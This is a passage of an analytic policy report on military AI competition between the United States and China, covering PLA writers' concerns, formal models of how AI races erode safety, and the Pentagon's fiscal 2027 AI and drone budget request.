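- **Trust.** The authors worried that nobody can explain why a neural network reaches a given answer, and that commanders would therefore ignore it or rely on it blindly. Some feared that people could lose control of such systems and that a war could escalate as a result.
- **Data.** Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the Chinese military still keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. The services share data poorly, and exercises are too tame to stand in for combat.
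- **Networks and sensors.** Jamming can cut the links to drones, and underwater vehicles can hardly communicate at all. A sensor-industry official admitted that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Others feared that an enemy could corrupt the data on which a system is trained without anyone noticing.
- **Standards and testing.** Developers were building unmanned vessels and other equipment without common standards, which makes them hard to connect. Several authors complained that the PLA had no adequate standards for testing intelligent weapons, and some pointed out that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

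Chinese military writers suggested using simulated data, algorithms that learn from few examples and help from commercial companies to address the problems they saw with military AI, and they still wanted China to go ahead with it. Most of those Bresnick cites thought AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races but also saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

Many of the people who study and build military AI in China worry about control in much the same terms as their American counterparts. This bears on Trump's claim that America's competitors field such systems with little regard for human oversight, but it is weak evidence of what the PLA does in practice, and Bresnick does not claim that these experts influence it. He also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, reasonably, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. But researchers everywhere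 recommend more research, so the method could make the gaps look larger than they are.

*Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee, 2023) found that most Chinese analysts thought the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI. Wang and colleagues found continuing complaints about data in articles from 2024 and 2025. PLA writers now also worry that officers do not understand AI well enough to question it, that language models invent facts, and that software will trap commanders in an "information cocoon" by hiding whatever does not fit its patterns. Some expect AI to change the fog of war but not remove it.

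The two studies disagree on one point. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI slipping out of human control, concerns that many of the writers Bresnick studied had raised. The most likely reason is that the studies drew on different kinds of articles. Bresnick searched for articles about deterrence and strategic stability, whose authors routinely discuss escalation, while many of the later articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed were technical papers on subjects such as tracking ships. Chinese experts may instead have stopped worrying, or become more careful about what they publish as political controls tightened.

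The PLA's purchasing notices suggest much more urgency. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analyses thousands of the PLA's requests to suppliers. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Bresnick and his colleagues concluded that the PLA "is delivering", with short development schedules and experiments in almost every field, though they agreed that it still lacks combat experience and important data. These weaknesses are consistent with the urgency, because an army that knows it is behind has good reason to order prototypes quickly.

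### Party control and machine advice

The Communist Party worries about the PLA's loyalty as well as its skill. In his July speech, Xi repeated that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command" (Gokce 2026, *China's Xi urges modernization of national defense, armed forces*). The speech followed corruption investigations into senior commanders and former defence ministers, according to EFE's *Xi Jinping insta al Ejército chino a acelerar el uso militar*. Heath (2025) argues in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* that the PLA is still organised to keep the party in power rather than to fight a war.

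The party also doubts its officers' competence. PLA writers have long complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their forces or deal with surprises. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China's leaders do not trust the chain of command to keep up in a fast-moving war, which makes software that predicts the enemy's actions and suggests what to do very attractive. The same software could let a headquarters in Beijing watch and direct distant units more closely and depend less on the officers in between.

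Distrust can also make the party wary of machines, because software has no loyalty to test and a political officer cannot discipline it. In April 2026 the newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) carried an official article on keeping the gun in the hands of people loyal to the party. Two PLA officers, Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng, wrote a report in 2025 on what unmanned warfare means for political work in the armed forces. According to Gertz's *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare*, they expect unmanned warfare to become a primary mode of combat but insist on the party's control over operations.

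It is hard to say how the party will settle this. Wang and colleagues looked for PLA articles on making AI politically reliable and found none, although China's civilian regulators have written many rules about what AI may say. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems are reliable. On the evidence, I think the party will keep firm control of the decision to fight but let machines do more once it has given the order.

 

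Political control also does not guarantee human judgment, because a commander can wait for the party's order to attack and then accept every target the software proposes. Bresnick and his co-authors fear that the PLA will be tempted to use AI in place of its weak officers, and that relying on it too much could lead the PLA to misread an enemy's military or diplomatic signals. Some PLA writers see the danger too. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI cannot take responsibility for what it recommends, so the people who use it must know its limits and be accountable for the result.

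### Beijing's public position

Chinese officials regularly say that China does not take part in arms races, and they accuse Washington of starting them by pursuing absolute military superiority. In a December 2021 position paper, the government asked all countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Wang and colleagues report that when Google relaxed its restrictions on military uses of its AI in 2025, a PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argue that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States, to intervene abroad, because it would risk fewer of its own soldiers.

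China also supports UN talks on autonomous weapons, and in 2018 it said that it favoured a ban on using them, though not on developing them. The ban would cover very little, because of how China defines the weapons. In a working paper that year it listed five characteristics:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
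4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

Hardly any army would want a weapon that meets China's definition of an autonomous weapon. A radar-hunting drone that counts as autonomous under US Directive 3000.09 falls outside China's definition because it attacks only radars, and an off switch would also be enough to exclude it. China could sign a ban based on its definition and still build every swarm its generals describe.

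### A Chinese reading of NSPM-11

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which appeared less than three weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11, interprets the memorandum mainly as an extension of state power over AI companies. It argues that Washington leaves companies less room to set their own limits by forbidding suppliers to disable or alter their systems.

On military matters, the Fudan writers focus on what outsiders cannot see. Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 and allowed for a classified annex, so other countries will find it hard to tell how the rules on human oversight have changed. Governments know little about how their rivals use AI and have no reliable way to report accidents to each other. The Fudan writers fear that faster systems could make a local clash look like a strategic signal. They also expect one country's acceleration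 to push others to catch up, a reaction Hegseth and Trump left out.

The paper describes a security dilemma fairly and is less partisan than most official Chinese statements. It relies heavily on American experts, including Horowitz, and does not claim that escalation is inevitable. But its writers are academics addressing foreign readers in English. The paper says that "other major countries" will adjust their policies without saying what China will do, and it does not discuss how little China discloses.

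### How far to believe public statements

How much a Chinese statement reveals depends largely on its audience. Five-year plans and Xi's speeches set priorities for officials, and Tang notes that the party has backed the latest plan with detailed regulations and has purged officers who might have resisted. These statements are good evidence of what the leadership wants but poor evidence of what the PLA has achieved. In March 2026, when a spokesman first listed intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending, a Chinese military expert said the work had "only just begun" (Guo 2026, *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读*).

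Military newspapers exist partly to encourage the troops and impress foreigners, so their editors tend to leave out embarrassing weaknesses. Journal articles are more candid because their authors are writing for other specialists, but many of them have no access to secret programmes, and those who do cannot write about them. The specialists also have a motive to stress the American lead, because a rival's lead is a good argument for funding in both Beijing and Washington.

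Translation also affects what English-language readers learn about Chinese military thinking. Gertz's account of the report by Zhao and Zhang opens with plans to kill enemy generals by drone, but two officers' ideas are not doctrine. Diplomatic statements are the weakest evidence of plans, because China can oppose an arms race in general terms without giving anything up.

Wang and colleagues found both research papers and news reports on AI in PLA warehouses and training, with accounts from units in several regions. They found a great deal of theory about using AI for faster kill chains and cooperating swarms, but no evidence that operational units use it this way. The PLA may be keeping such uses secret, or may not have them yet.

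## The case that racing makes both sides less safe

Washington cannot tell whether the PLA is hiding advanced uses of AI or does not have them yet. People who think the race itself is the danger see such doubts as a large part of the problem. They expect both governments to hurry and their efforts to largely cancel out. Researchers have modelled this argument mathematically and found that it holds under some conditions and fails under others.

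### How haste could lower safety

A military that hurries is likely to test each system less. If it fields twice as many AI systems in a year with the same number of qualified testers, each system gets half the attention, even if nobody decides to lower the standard. People also understand new systems least. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) borrows the phrase "break-in period" from the analysts Geist and Lohn, who thought errors and misunderstandings were most likely just after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking a target. The risk should fall as people learn how the system behaves. A military that gets each new commercial model within 30 days of release, as Hegseth wants, may be in a break-in period most of the time.

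Racing also encourages secrecy, and planners who cannot see what a rival has tend to prepare for the worst. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, report that when the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

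Secrecy does not always set off a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting one, because its rivals did not know how far it had got. The danger is greater when rivals know a programme exists but cannot measure it, which is largely true of military AI in both countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often imprecise. They also worry that two governments that cannot measure each other's strength may underestimate each other and both expect to win a war.

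The last danger is speed in a crisis. American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks several times during the Cold War, and people had to doubt the reports in time. Military AI is meant to shorten the time between a warning and a response. One side's software might misclassify an exercise as preparation for an attack and recommend moving missile launchers, and the other side's software might treat that movement as confirmation that war is coming. Some analysts call this kind of escalation a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crashes" caused by automated trading. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a similar danger in smaller wars that draw in great powers. Cold War leaders had hours to decide and could restrain or disown their allies, and faster systems would make it harder to do either.

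AI could also give leaders more time, if it analysed a warning in seconds and left them the rest of the hour to think. Rendall and his co-authors accept that AI might make some decisions more rational. The danger comes if each side instead uses the time saved to act sooner, because it expects the other to do the same.

### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when two states would hurry. Each is about to field a new military AI system and can either test it fully or field it early. A state that fields early while the other tests gets ahead. Being ahead is worth 10 points, parity 5 and being behind 0. Fielding early subtracts 3 points for expected failures, such as accidents and strikes on the wrong target.

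If the rival tests, fielding early is worth 7 (10 minus 3), while testing is worth 5. If the rival fields early, doing the same is worth 2 (5 minus 3), while testing leaves the state behind with 0. Each state therefore does better by fielding early, whatever the other does. Both do so, neither gets ahead, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 5 it would have had if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race in the same terms.

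The result changes if one of the numbers does:

| What a lead is worth and failures cost | If the rival tests | If the rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Lead 10, failures 3 | Test 5, field early 7 | Test 0, field early 2 |
| Lead 7, failures 3 | Test 5, field early 4 | Test 0, field early 2 |
| Lead 10, failures 6 | Test 5, field early 4 | Test 0, field early −1 |

When a lead is worth only 7, a state should test if it expects its rival to test and hurry if it expects its rival to hurry. The two choices are equally good when the rival has a one-in-three chance of hurrying, since testing is then worth two-thirds of 5 and hurrying is worth two-thirds of 4 plus one-third of 2, both about 3.3. A government that puts the chance at 30% should test and one that puts it at 40% should hurry, even though the evidence behind the two estimates might be almost identical. These beliefs can also be self-fulfilling,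 because a state that hurries out of fear gives its rival a good reason to hurry too.

If a lead is still worth 10 but failures subtract 6, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A state that tests while its rival rushes gets 0, which is better than the −1 it would get by rushing too.

People who disagree about the race are often thinking of different rows of this table. Hegseth's strategy fits the first row, because he thinks that coming second would be disastrous and that imperfect systems are tolerable. Critics who think a software lead lasts only months are closer to the second row, and those who expect untested systems to cause terrible accidents are in the third. A government could also be in different rows for different systems, so it could sensibly adopt office chatbots quickly while taking time to test targeting software.

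The rival's actual behaviour changes the right choice only in the second row. In the first, a state should hurry even if its rival is being careful, and in the third it should test even if its rival is reckless. Trump's claim that America's competitors pay little regard to human oversight would therefore be a good argument for haste only in the second row, where a lead is worth having but not worth rushing to take from a cautious rival. Reassurance could also work there. It could not work in the first row, because each state would gain by promising to test and then breaking its word.

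### What the formal models find

The best-known model of this kind is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

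Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on the enmity between teams, falling from 1 at zero enmity, when it does not mind who wins, to 0 at maximum enmity, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. They describe how teams might reach it by repeatedly cutting their precautions slightly in response to one another. The equilibrium becomes more dangerous as enmity grows, and usually as more teams join. It becomes safer when skill matters more than corner-cutting.

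Surprisingly, more information can make the race more dangerous in this model. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With enmity at half the maximum and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everything.

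Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors added luck, using the term decisiveness for how much a small advantage raises the chance of victory. They found that decisive races are usually the most dangerous. Knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise openness helps, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less hard. They cite the Soviet satellite Sputnik as an example of a close and open race, since the United States responded by hurrying its own delayed satellite into orbit within four months. They cite the missile gap as an example of a race under secrecy. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, and the missile figures show how much the United States built, not how carefully it tested.

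So more information about a rival is most likely to raise the risk when the two sides are close, hostile, and convinced that a small lead will decide everything. Much of military AI is probably not that decisive, since the side with slightly better planning software can still lose a war for lack of drones. But in the model, the risk depends on how decisive the states think the race is. Officials who believe that "speed wins" have the strongest reason to cut corners, especially when they see China catching up.

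Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser fields its system too, as is sure to happen with military AI. The more the loser's precautions matter to the overall risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

Stafford and his co-authors modelled a choice closer to the one generals face, which is whether to deploy now or wait. In the model, two states gain knowledge of a technology at random over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. The model is about how much care states take, unlike the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson's older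 model of arms spending.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, enmity never makes the race safer, and the effect of a gap between the two states depends on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard is. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or would not much mind losing. But a hostile and fairly capable laggard gambles on an immature system as its best chance of winning, and the risk falls if it catches up. The PLA might be in this position, since most of the Chinese experts Bresnick studied thought their country was behind, and Chinese strategists hope to "overtake on the curve". If so, a bigger American lead could make China more reckless, at least until the lead became so big that China gave up. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may work better than trying to manage the gap, and they do not conclude that anyone should help the laggard.

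They also found that making a technology safer can backfire. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, the most powerful version is also the one states understand least, and it has some chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If that chance is above about 20%, neither state deploys it. If safety research cuts the chance below about 17%, both states always deploy it, and the overall risk can rise. Economists call this risk compensation, as when people drive faster because their brakes are better. Further safety improvements reduce the danger, and they start to help sooner when enmity is high.

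Both sides can sometimes hold back without a treaty, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a growing chance of a disaster that ends their profits. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, the leader holds back until safety research or the rival catches up. At levels in between, either pattern can sustain itself.

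The invented game above has the same three zones. If a lead is worth 7, both states hurry when the loss from a failure is below 2, and both test when it is above 5. Between 2 and 5, each state does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Unlike Armstrong and his co-authors, they found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When each company can hide its progress for a while, one that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. The two results are compatible because teams in the older model choose their precautions only once, so knowing about a close rival can only make them less careful. Companies in the newer model keep watching each other, and each can speed up if the other does, which gives both a reason not to start racing. Military AI is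 more like the newer model, since the two countries will be making these choices for decades. But the delay before one side sees the other's progress is much longer in military AI, because governments hide more than companies do.

People in an experimental game also reacted to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything. Players were no more careful when the maximum chance of this was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict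 their choices.

The researchers then explored the data from 338 players and found that people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of choosing it were nearly twice as high if their opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Volunteers playing for small sums are also very different from a defence ministry. Still, the players behaved much like states in the middle row of the table, taking risks when they saw their rival do so.

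### Race talk and deregulation

Officials' beliefs about the rival depend partly on what their own side tells them. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban did not become law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the idea behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that if every country drops its safeguards to get ahead, all of them become more vulnerable.

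Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice rests on three false promises. One is a lasting lead, but he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This suggests that a lead is worth less than the race's supporters suppose. But the figure measures the models, and supporters of speed mostly worry about how quickly armed forces adopt them. A state may also be tempted to use a short-lived lead before it disappears.

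Abiri also disputes the claim that deregulation speeds up innovation. He argues that good rules often help companies by making clear what they must do, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. Much of the research he draws on is about environmental rules and may not apply to AI. He also rejects the remaining promise, greater national security. He thinks deregulation would make the country less secure by weakening defences against cyberattacks and disinformation, then by making biological weapons easier to develop, and eventually by releasing AI that nobody can control.

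His argument is about civilian regulation, so it applies to the armed forces only indirectly. The connection is closer than it used to be, because the Pentagon now buys the same commercial models that the public uses. If companies test those models less, the flaws they miss will reach the military too.

Rendall and his co-authors see three risks in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The United States could lose. The race could make war more likely by speeding up the automation of warfare and making each side fear that the balance of power was shifting. And whoever won, people could lose control of the AI. This last risk separates the race from earlier ones, because the winner could suffer as badly as the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when two states would each be better off pausing, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.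 A pause is much less attractive if the risk is 1%.

They also argue that the race is partly a story told in Washington. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that Washington has not always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. They fear that China will start racing because it believes the story.

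This argument is persuasive about superintelligence but much less so about military AI, which China is buying. The evidence for that includes thousands of PLA requests to suppliers and does not depend on what American officials say. Superintelligence and military AI are easy to confuse, which helps people who want to cite the PLA's drones as a reason to free AI companies from regulation.

### Armies want weapons that work

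The main objection to this argument is that armed forces have their own reasons to be careful. A faulty weapon can kill the soldiers who use it and lose the battle. Commanders dislike equipment that behaves unpredictably, and Xi has told the PLA to test its systems under realistic conditions. Kempkey and colleagues think it plausible that war pushes armies to deploy AI they cannot fully control, but only if the gains in speed and capability heavily outweigh the military's preference for reliable systems. In the game, this objection means setting the loss from failures at 6, which makes testing in each side's own interest.

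One reply is that other people bear some of the harm. Suppose, again for illustration, that fielding early still causes 6 in failures, but half of the harm lands on the other state. If its rival tests, a state now gets 7 by hurrying (10 minus its own 3) and 5 by testing. If its rival hurries, it gets −1 by hurrying and −3 by testing. Both states therefore hurry and end up with −1, which is worse than in the original game. Such harms are real. Criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed, and anthrax from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed more than 100 people in Sverdlovsk. The people harmed may be civilians in a war zone, whose deaths do not count against a programme's budget or schedule.

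Other harms appear only in war. A targeting program that mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers may do well in exercises for years if the exercises include no fuel trucks. Officials get immediate credit for fielding it quickly, while the harm comes in a later war, probably under a later official. This weakens the army's own incentive to be careful.

Militaries have also accepted heavy losses of their own. Stafford and his co-authors found that their main results held even when a disaster hurt only the state that caused it. They cite the Second World War, when the US military replaced its aircraft at great speed and accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The example shows that a military can care about reliability and still give up a great deal of it for speed. The haste was not necessarily a mistake, since a slower build-up might have led to more deaths at the front.

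The objection is strongest for equipment that fails visibly. If a drone crashes on its first flight, the army sends it back and its maker's reputation suffers. The objection is weaker for targeting software, because its mistakes may go unnoticed.

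## What the proposed US defence budget would spend on AI, and what Congress has done

The US defence budget request for fiscal 2027 includes about $112 billion for AI, command networks and drones. The Trump administration planned to get around nine-tenths of that from a reconciliation bill, but on 5 December 2026 the White House budget director acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass.

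### Why the totals differ

The Pentagon is asking for $1.45 trillion for itself, with $1.1 trillion in annual appropriations ("discretionary" in budget documents) and $350 billion through reconciliation ("mandatory"). That is $440.9 billion, or 44%, more than the fiscal 2026 total of $1,009 billion, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of the request.

The better-known $1.5 trillion covers national defence as a whole, including about $50 billion for departments other than the Pentagon, mainly for nuclear weapons. Pentagon officials told reporters in April that this broader figure consisted of $1.15 trillion of annual money and the same $350 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The slides in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) give the increase as about 42%. They don't show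 the calculation, but a 42% rise to $1.5 trillion implies about $1.06 trillion the year before, which is what the Pentagon got plus roughly $50 billion for the other departments. Both percentages are therefore correct for the budgets they cover. The "nearly 50%" in many news reports matches the round numbers Trump used in January, when he wrote that the 2027 budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion.

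The fiscal 2026 total included $151.5 billion in reconciliation money. If Congress passed the whole annual request but no reconciliation bill, the Pentagon would get $1.1 trillion, a rise of about 9%.

### What the AI money would buy

The Pentagon puts its investment in AI and in Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, at $58.5 billion:

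| Item | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Government-owned computing, the "AI Arsenal" | 46.0 |
| Putting available AI into weapons, networks and office work | 6.8 |
| Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data | 2.3 |
| Research on new AI techniques | 2.2 |
| Remainder, not itemised | 1.2 |

Nearly four-fifths of the money is for computing. The AI Arsenal would consist of hardened data centres cleared for secret work, supercomputers, and large numbers of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Officials want a central core for training models, regional centres next to the combatant commands, and computers in containers that units could take into the field. The intelligence agencies would also use it. Officials introduce the plan with the words "To win the AI arms race", and call the Pentagon's current practice of buying GPUs in scattered clusters "fiscally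 unsustainable".

Buying in bulk could well be cheaper, and running secret work on the government's own machines avoids some security risks. But the plan also pays for some sites that contractors would own and operate. The Pentagon would still depend on commercial companies for AI models, so owning the computers would not settle its disputes with suppliers over how the armed forces may use those models. The schedule is also vague. When DefenseScoop asked about the timeline, a Pentagon official pointed to the White House's 2025 AI plan and said the computing would be essential across the government.

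News reports have put the AI Arsenal at $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. The line items in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) explain why. The Pentagon split the project among three accounts:

- $29.5 billion is in a general equipment line for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported this part.
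- $4.2 billion is in an equipment line for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported this part and treated it as the whole programme.
- $12.3 billion is in the same agency's operations account, the kind of money that normally pays for services and running costs.

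Together they total exactly $46 billion. Only the $4.2 billion equipment line carries the project's name, so a search of the procurement tables for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence" would find less than a tenth of the total. The equipment line had no funding in 2025 or 2026.

The reconciliation request also includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified, and an extra $500 million for the Pace-Setting Projects at the centre of Hegseth's January strategy. The computing would get 92 times as much as that extra money. The Pentagon's wider science and technology budget would fall 8% to $25.7 billion. Officials say this is partly because they dropped weak or non-military research and partly because one-time money let them start some work early.

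### What Drone Dominance would buy

Drone Dominance, Hegseth's programme to buy drones in bulk, would get $53.6 billion, in five parts:

| Part | Request ($ billion) | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | 16.85 | Uncrewed craft for air, land, sea and underwater |
| Counter-drone defence | 14.4 | Protection for more than 250 sites, including interceptors |
| Contested logistics | 13.53 | Leased sites and thousands of container platforms for supplying drones under attack |
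| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software and controls that let drones work together |
| Force generation | 4.32 | Operators, exercises, integration and upkeep |

Less than a third of the money would go directly on drones, and about 8% would go on the part closest to AI, the software that lets them cooperate. This split may be reasonable, because a drone is of little use without trained operators or a supply line. But much of what people call AI spending is for containers, interceptors and training.

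The Pentagon also plans to spend money on drones and counter-drone defences outside the programme. In all, it wants $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, four times the $13.4 billion it requested a year earlier, and $20.6 billion for counter-drone work, nearly seven times the earlier $3.1 billion. The $13.4 billion did not cover AI computing, so it is not comparable with the full $112 billion. Officials also describe Drone Dominance and the AI Arsenal as "multi-year" investments, so comparing them with a single year's request exaggerates the increase.

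Under the request, the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which succeeded the Replicator initiative, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, about 240 times its current level. The group's budget line includes all of the Drone Dominance request, and the remaining $1 billion or so is presumably in the annual request. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said that the services would carry out many of the programmes, so the group would not spend all of this money itself.

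The Pentagon put the whole $53.6 billion in a research and development account. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs resources for the joint force, argued that this suits technology that changes within weeks. He said research money can buy equipment, but "you just typically don't buy a large lot of one particular thing". A month later James Mazol, deputy to the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, said some of the money was for "buying platforms en masse", as Defense One (2026) reported. The two statements seem to conflict unless the Pentagon intends to buy many models in moderate numbers.

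Congress would also learn less from a research line than it normally does from a procurement line. In the same list of requests, the Pentagon gives a price and a quantity for 1,429 Patriot interceptors and for five fireboats, but it gives only a total for the drone line, with further information available only at a higher classification. At a hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, questioned Michael about the group's growth and asked whether Pentagon policy had kept up, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Michael agreed that Directive 3000.09 needed updating.

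### How much of the request is for AI

The $58.5 billion and $53.6 billion total $112.1 billion, or about 7.5% of $1.5 trillion. Even if all of it were new spending, it would make up only about a quarter of the Pentagon's $440.9 billion increase. The request has items bigger than either, including $102.2 billion for air power and $113.1 billion of reconciliation money for the defence industry.

The 7.5% figure depends on what counts as AI. Counting only the $58.5 billion and the software that lets drones cooperate gives $63 billion, or 4.2%. Adding the drone and counter-drone spending outside Drone Dominance gives about $133 billion, or nearly 9%. Neither count includes AI inside other weapons. Michael told senators that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, also has "an autonomous element".

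The AI Arsenal and Drone Dominance account for $99.6 billion (89%) of the $112 billion, and the Pentagon requested all $99.6 billion through reconciliation. The share that depends on reconciliation could be slightly higher, since the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence and the $500 million for the Pace-Setting Projects also depend on it and may be included in the $58.5 billion.

### Congress and the one-time money

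Republican leaders were divided over reconciliation before the full request arrived. In February, the chairs of the two armed services committees, Mike Rogers in the House and Roger Wicker in the Senate, supported another reconciliation bill with $450 billion for national security. Mitch McConnell, chair of the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, wanted most or all of the money in the annual budget. Chris Coons, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the Pentagon should first explain how it was spending the $150 billion it got in 2025, according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026).

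When the details came out, some Republicans said they still didn't know what the extra money was for. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, said the administration appeared to lack "a complete plan", according to NDTV Profit's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Plan Draws Rare Republican Pushback*. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, saw no way for Republicans to pass a large defence increase that summer.

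The House went furthest. In June its appropriations committee approved an annual defence bill close to the administration's total but called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reported. Financial Express' *The Pentagon's $1.5 trn bill* reports that in July the full House passed its version of the NDAA by 216 votes to 212, with only six Democrats in favour, and then a budget resolution by 216 to 214. The resolution, the first step towards reconciliation, allowed $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of what the administration wanted.

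Even the full $60 billion would not have covered the AI Arsenal and Drone Dominance. House Republicans meant it for urgent needs related to the war in Iran, mostly munitions and operating costs, and hoped to deal with the larger request in a later bill. The Senate had not considered a budget resolution by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

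The administration was still asking for the full amount on 14 October, when Hegseth called $350 billion a minimum and said about $50 billion of it would go to autonomous and robotic systems (MeriTalk, 2026). By the end of the month, however, defence officials and congressional staff were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion, according to a Politico report summarised in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026). That is roughly the annual request without the reconciliation money.

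Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Reconciliation is useful to a president only when his party controls both chambers, so Republicans had about two months left to use it. Senate Republicans passed an internal resolution on 10 November urging a bill before then. But Republicans still disagreed about its size, and members who had lost or were retiring might not turn up to vote.

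Democrats now have little reason to settle before January. Adam Smith, who is expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants a policy that "does not require a defence budget in excess of $1 trillion", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defence Budget Faces Democratic Blockade* (2026). Democrats were considering a total close to $1 trillion, about the same as the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 total, including that year's reconciliation money.

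### The Senate committee's draft

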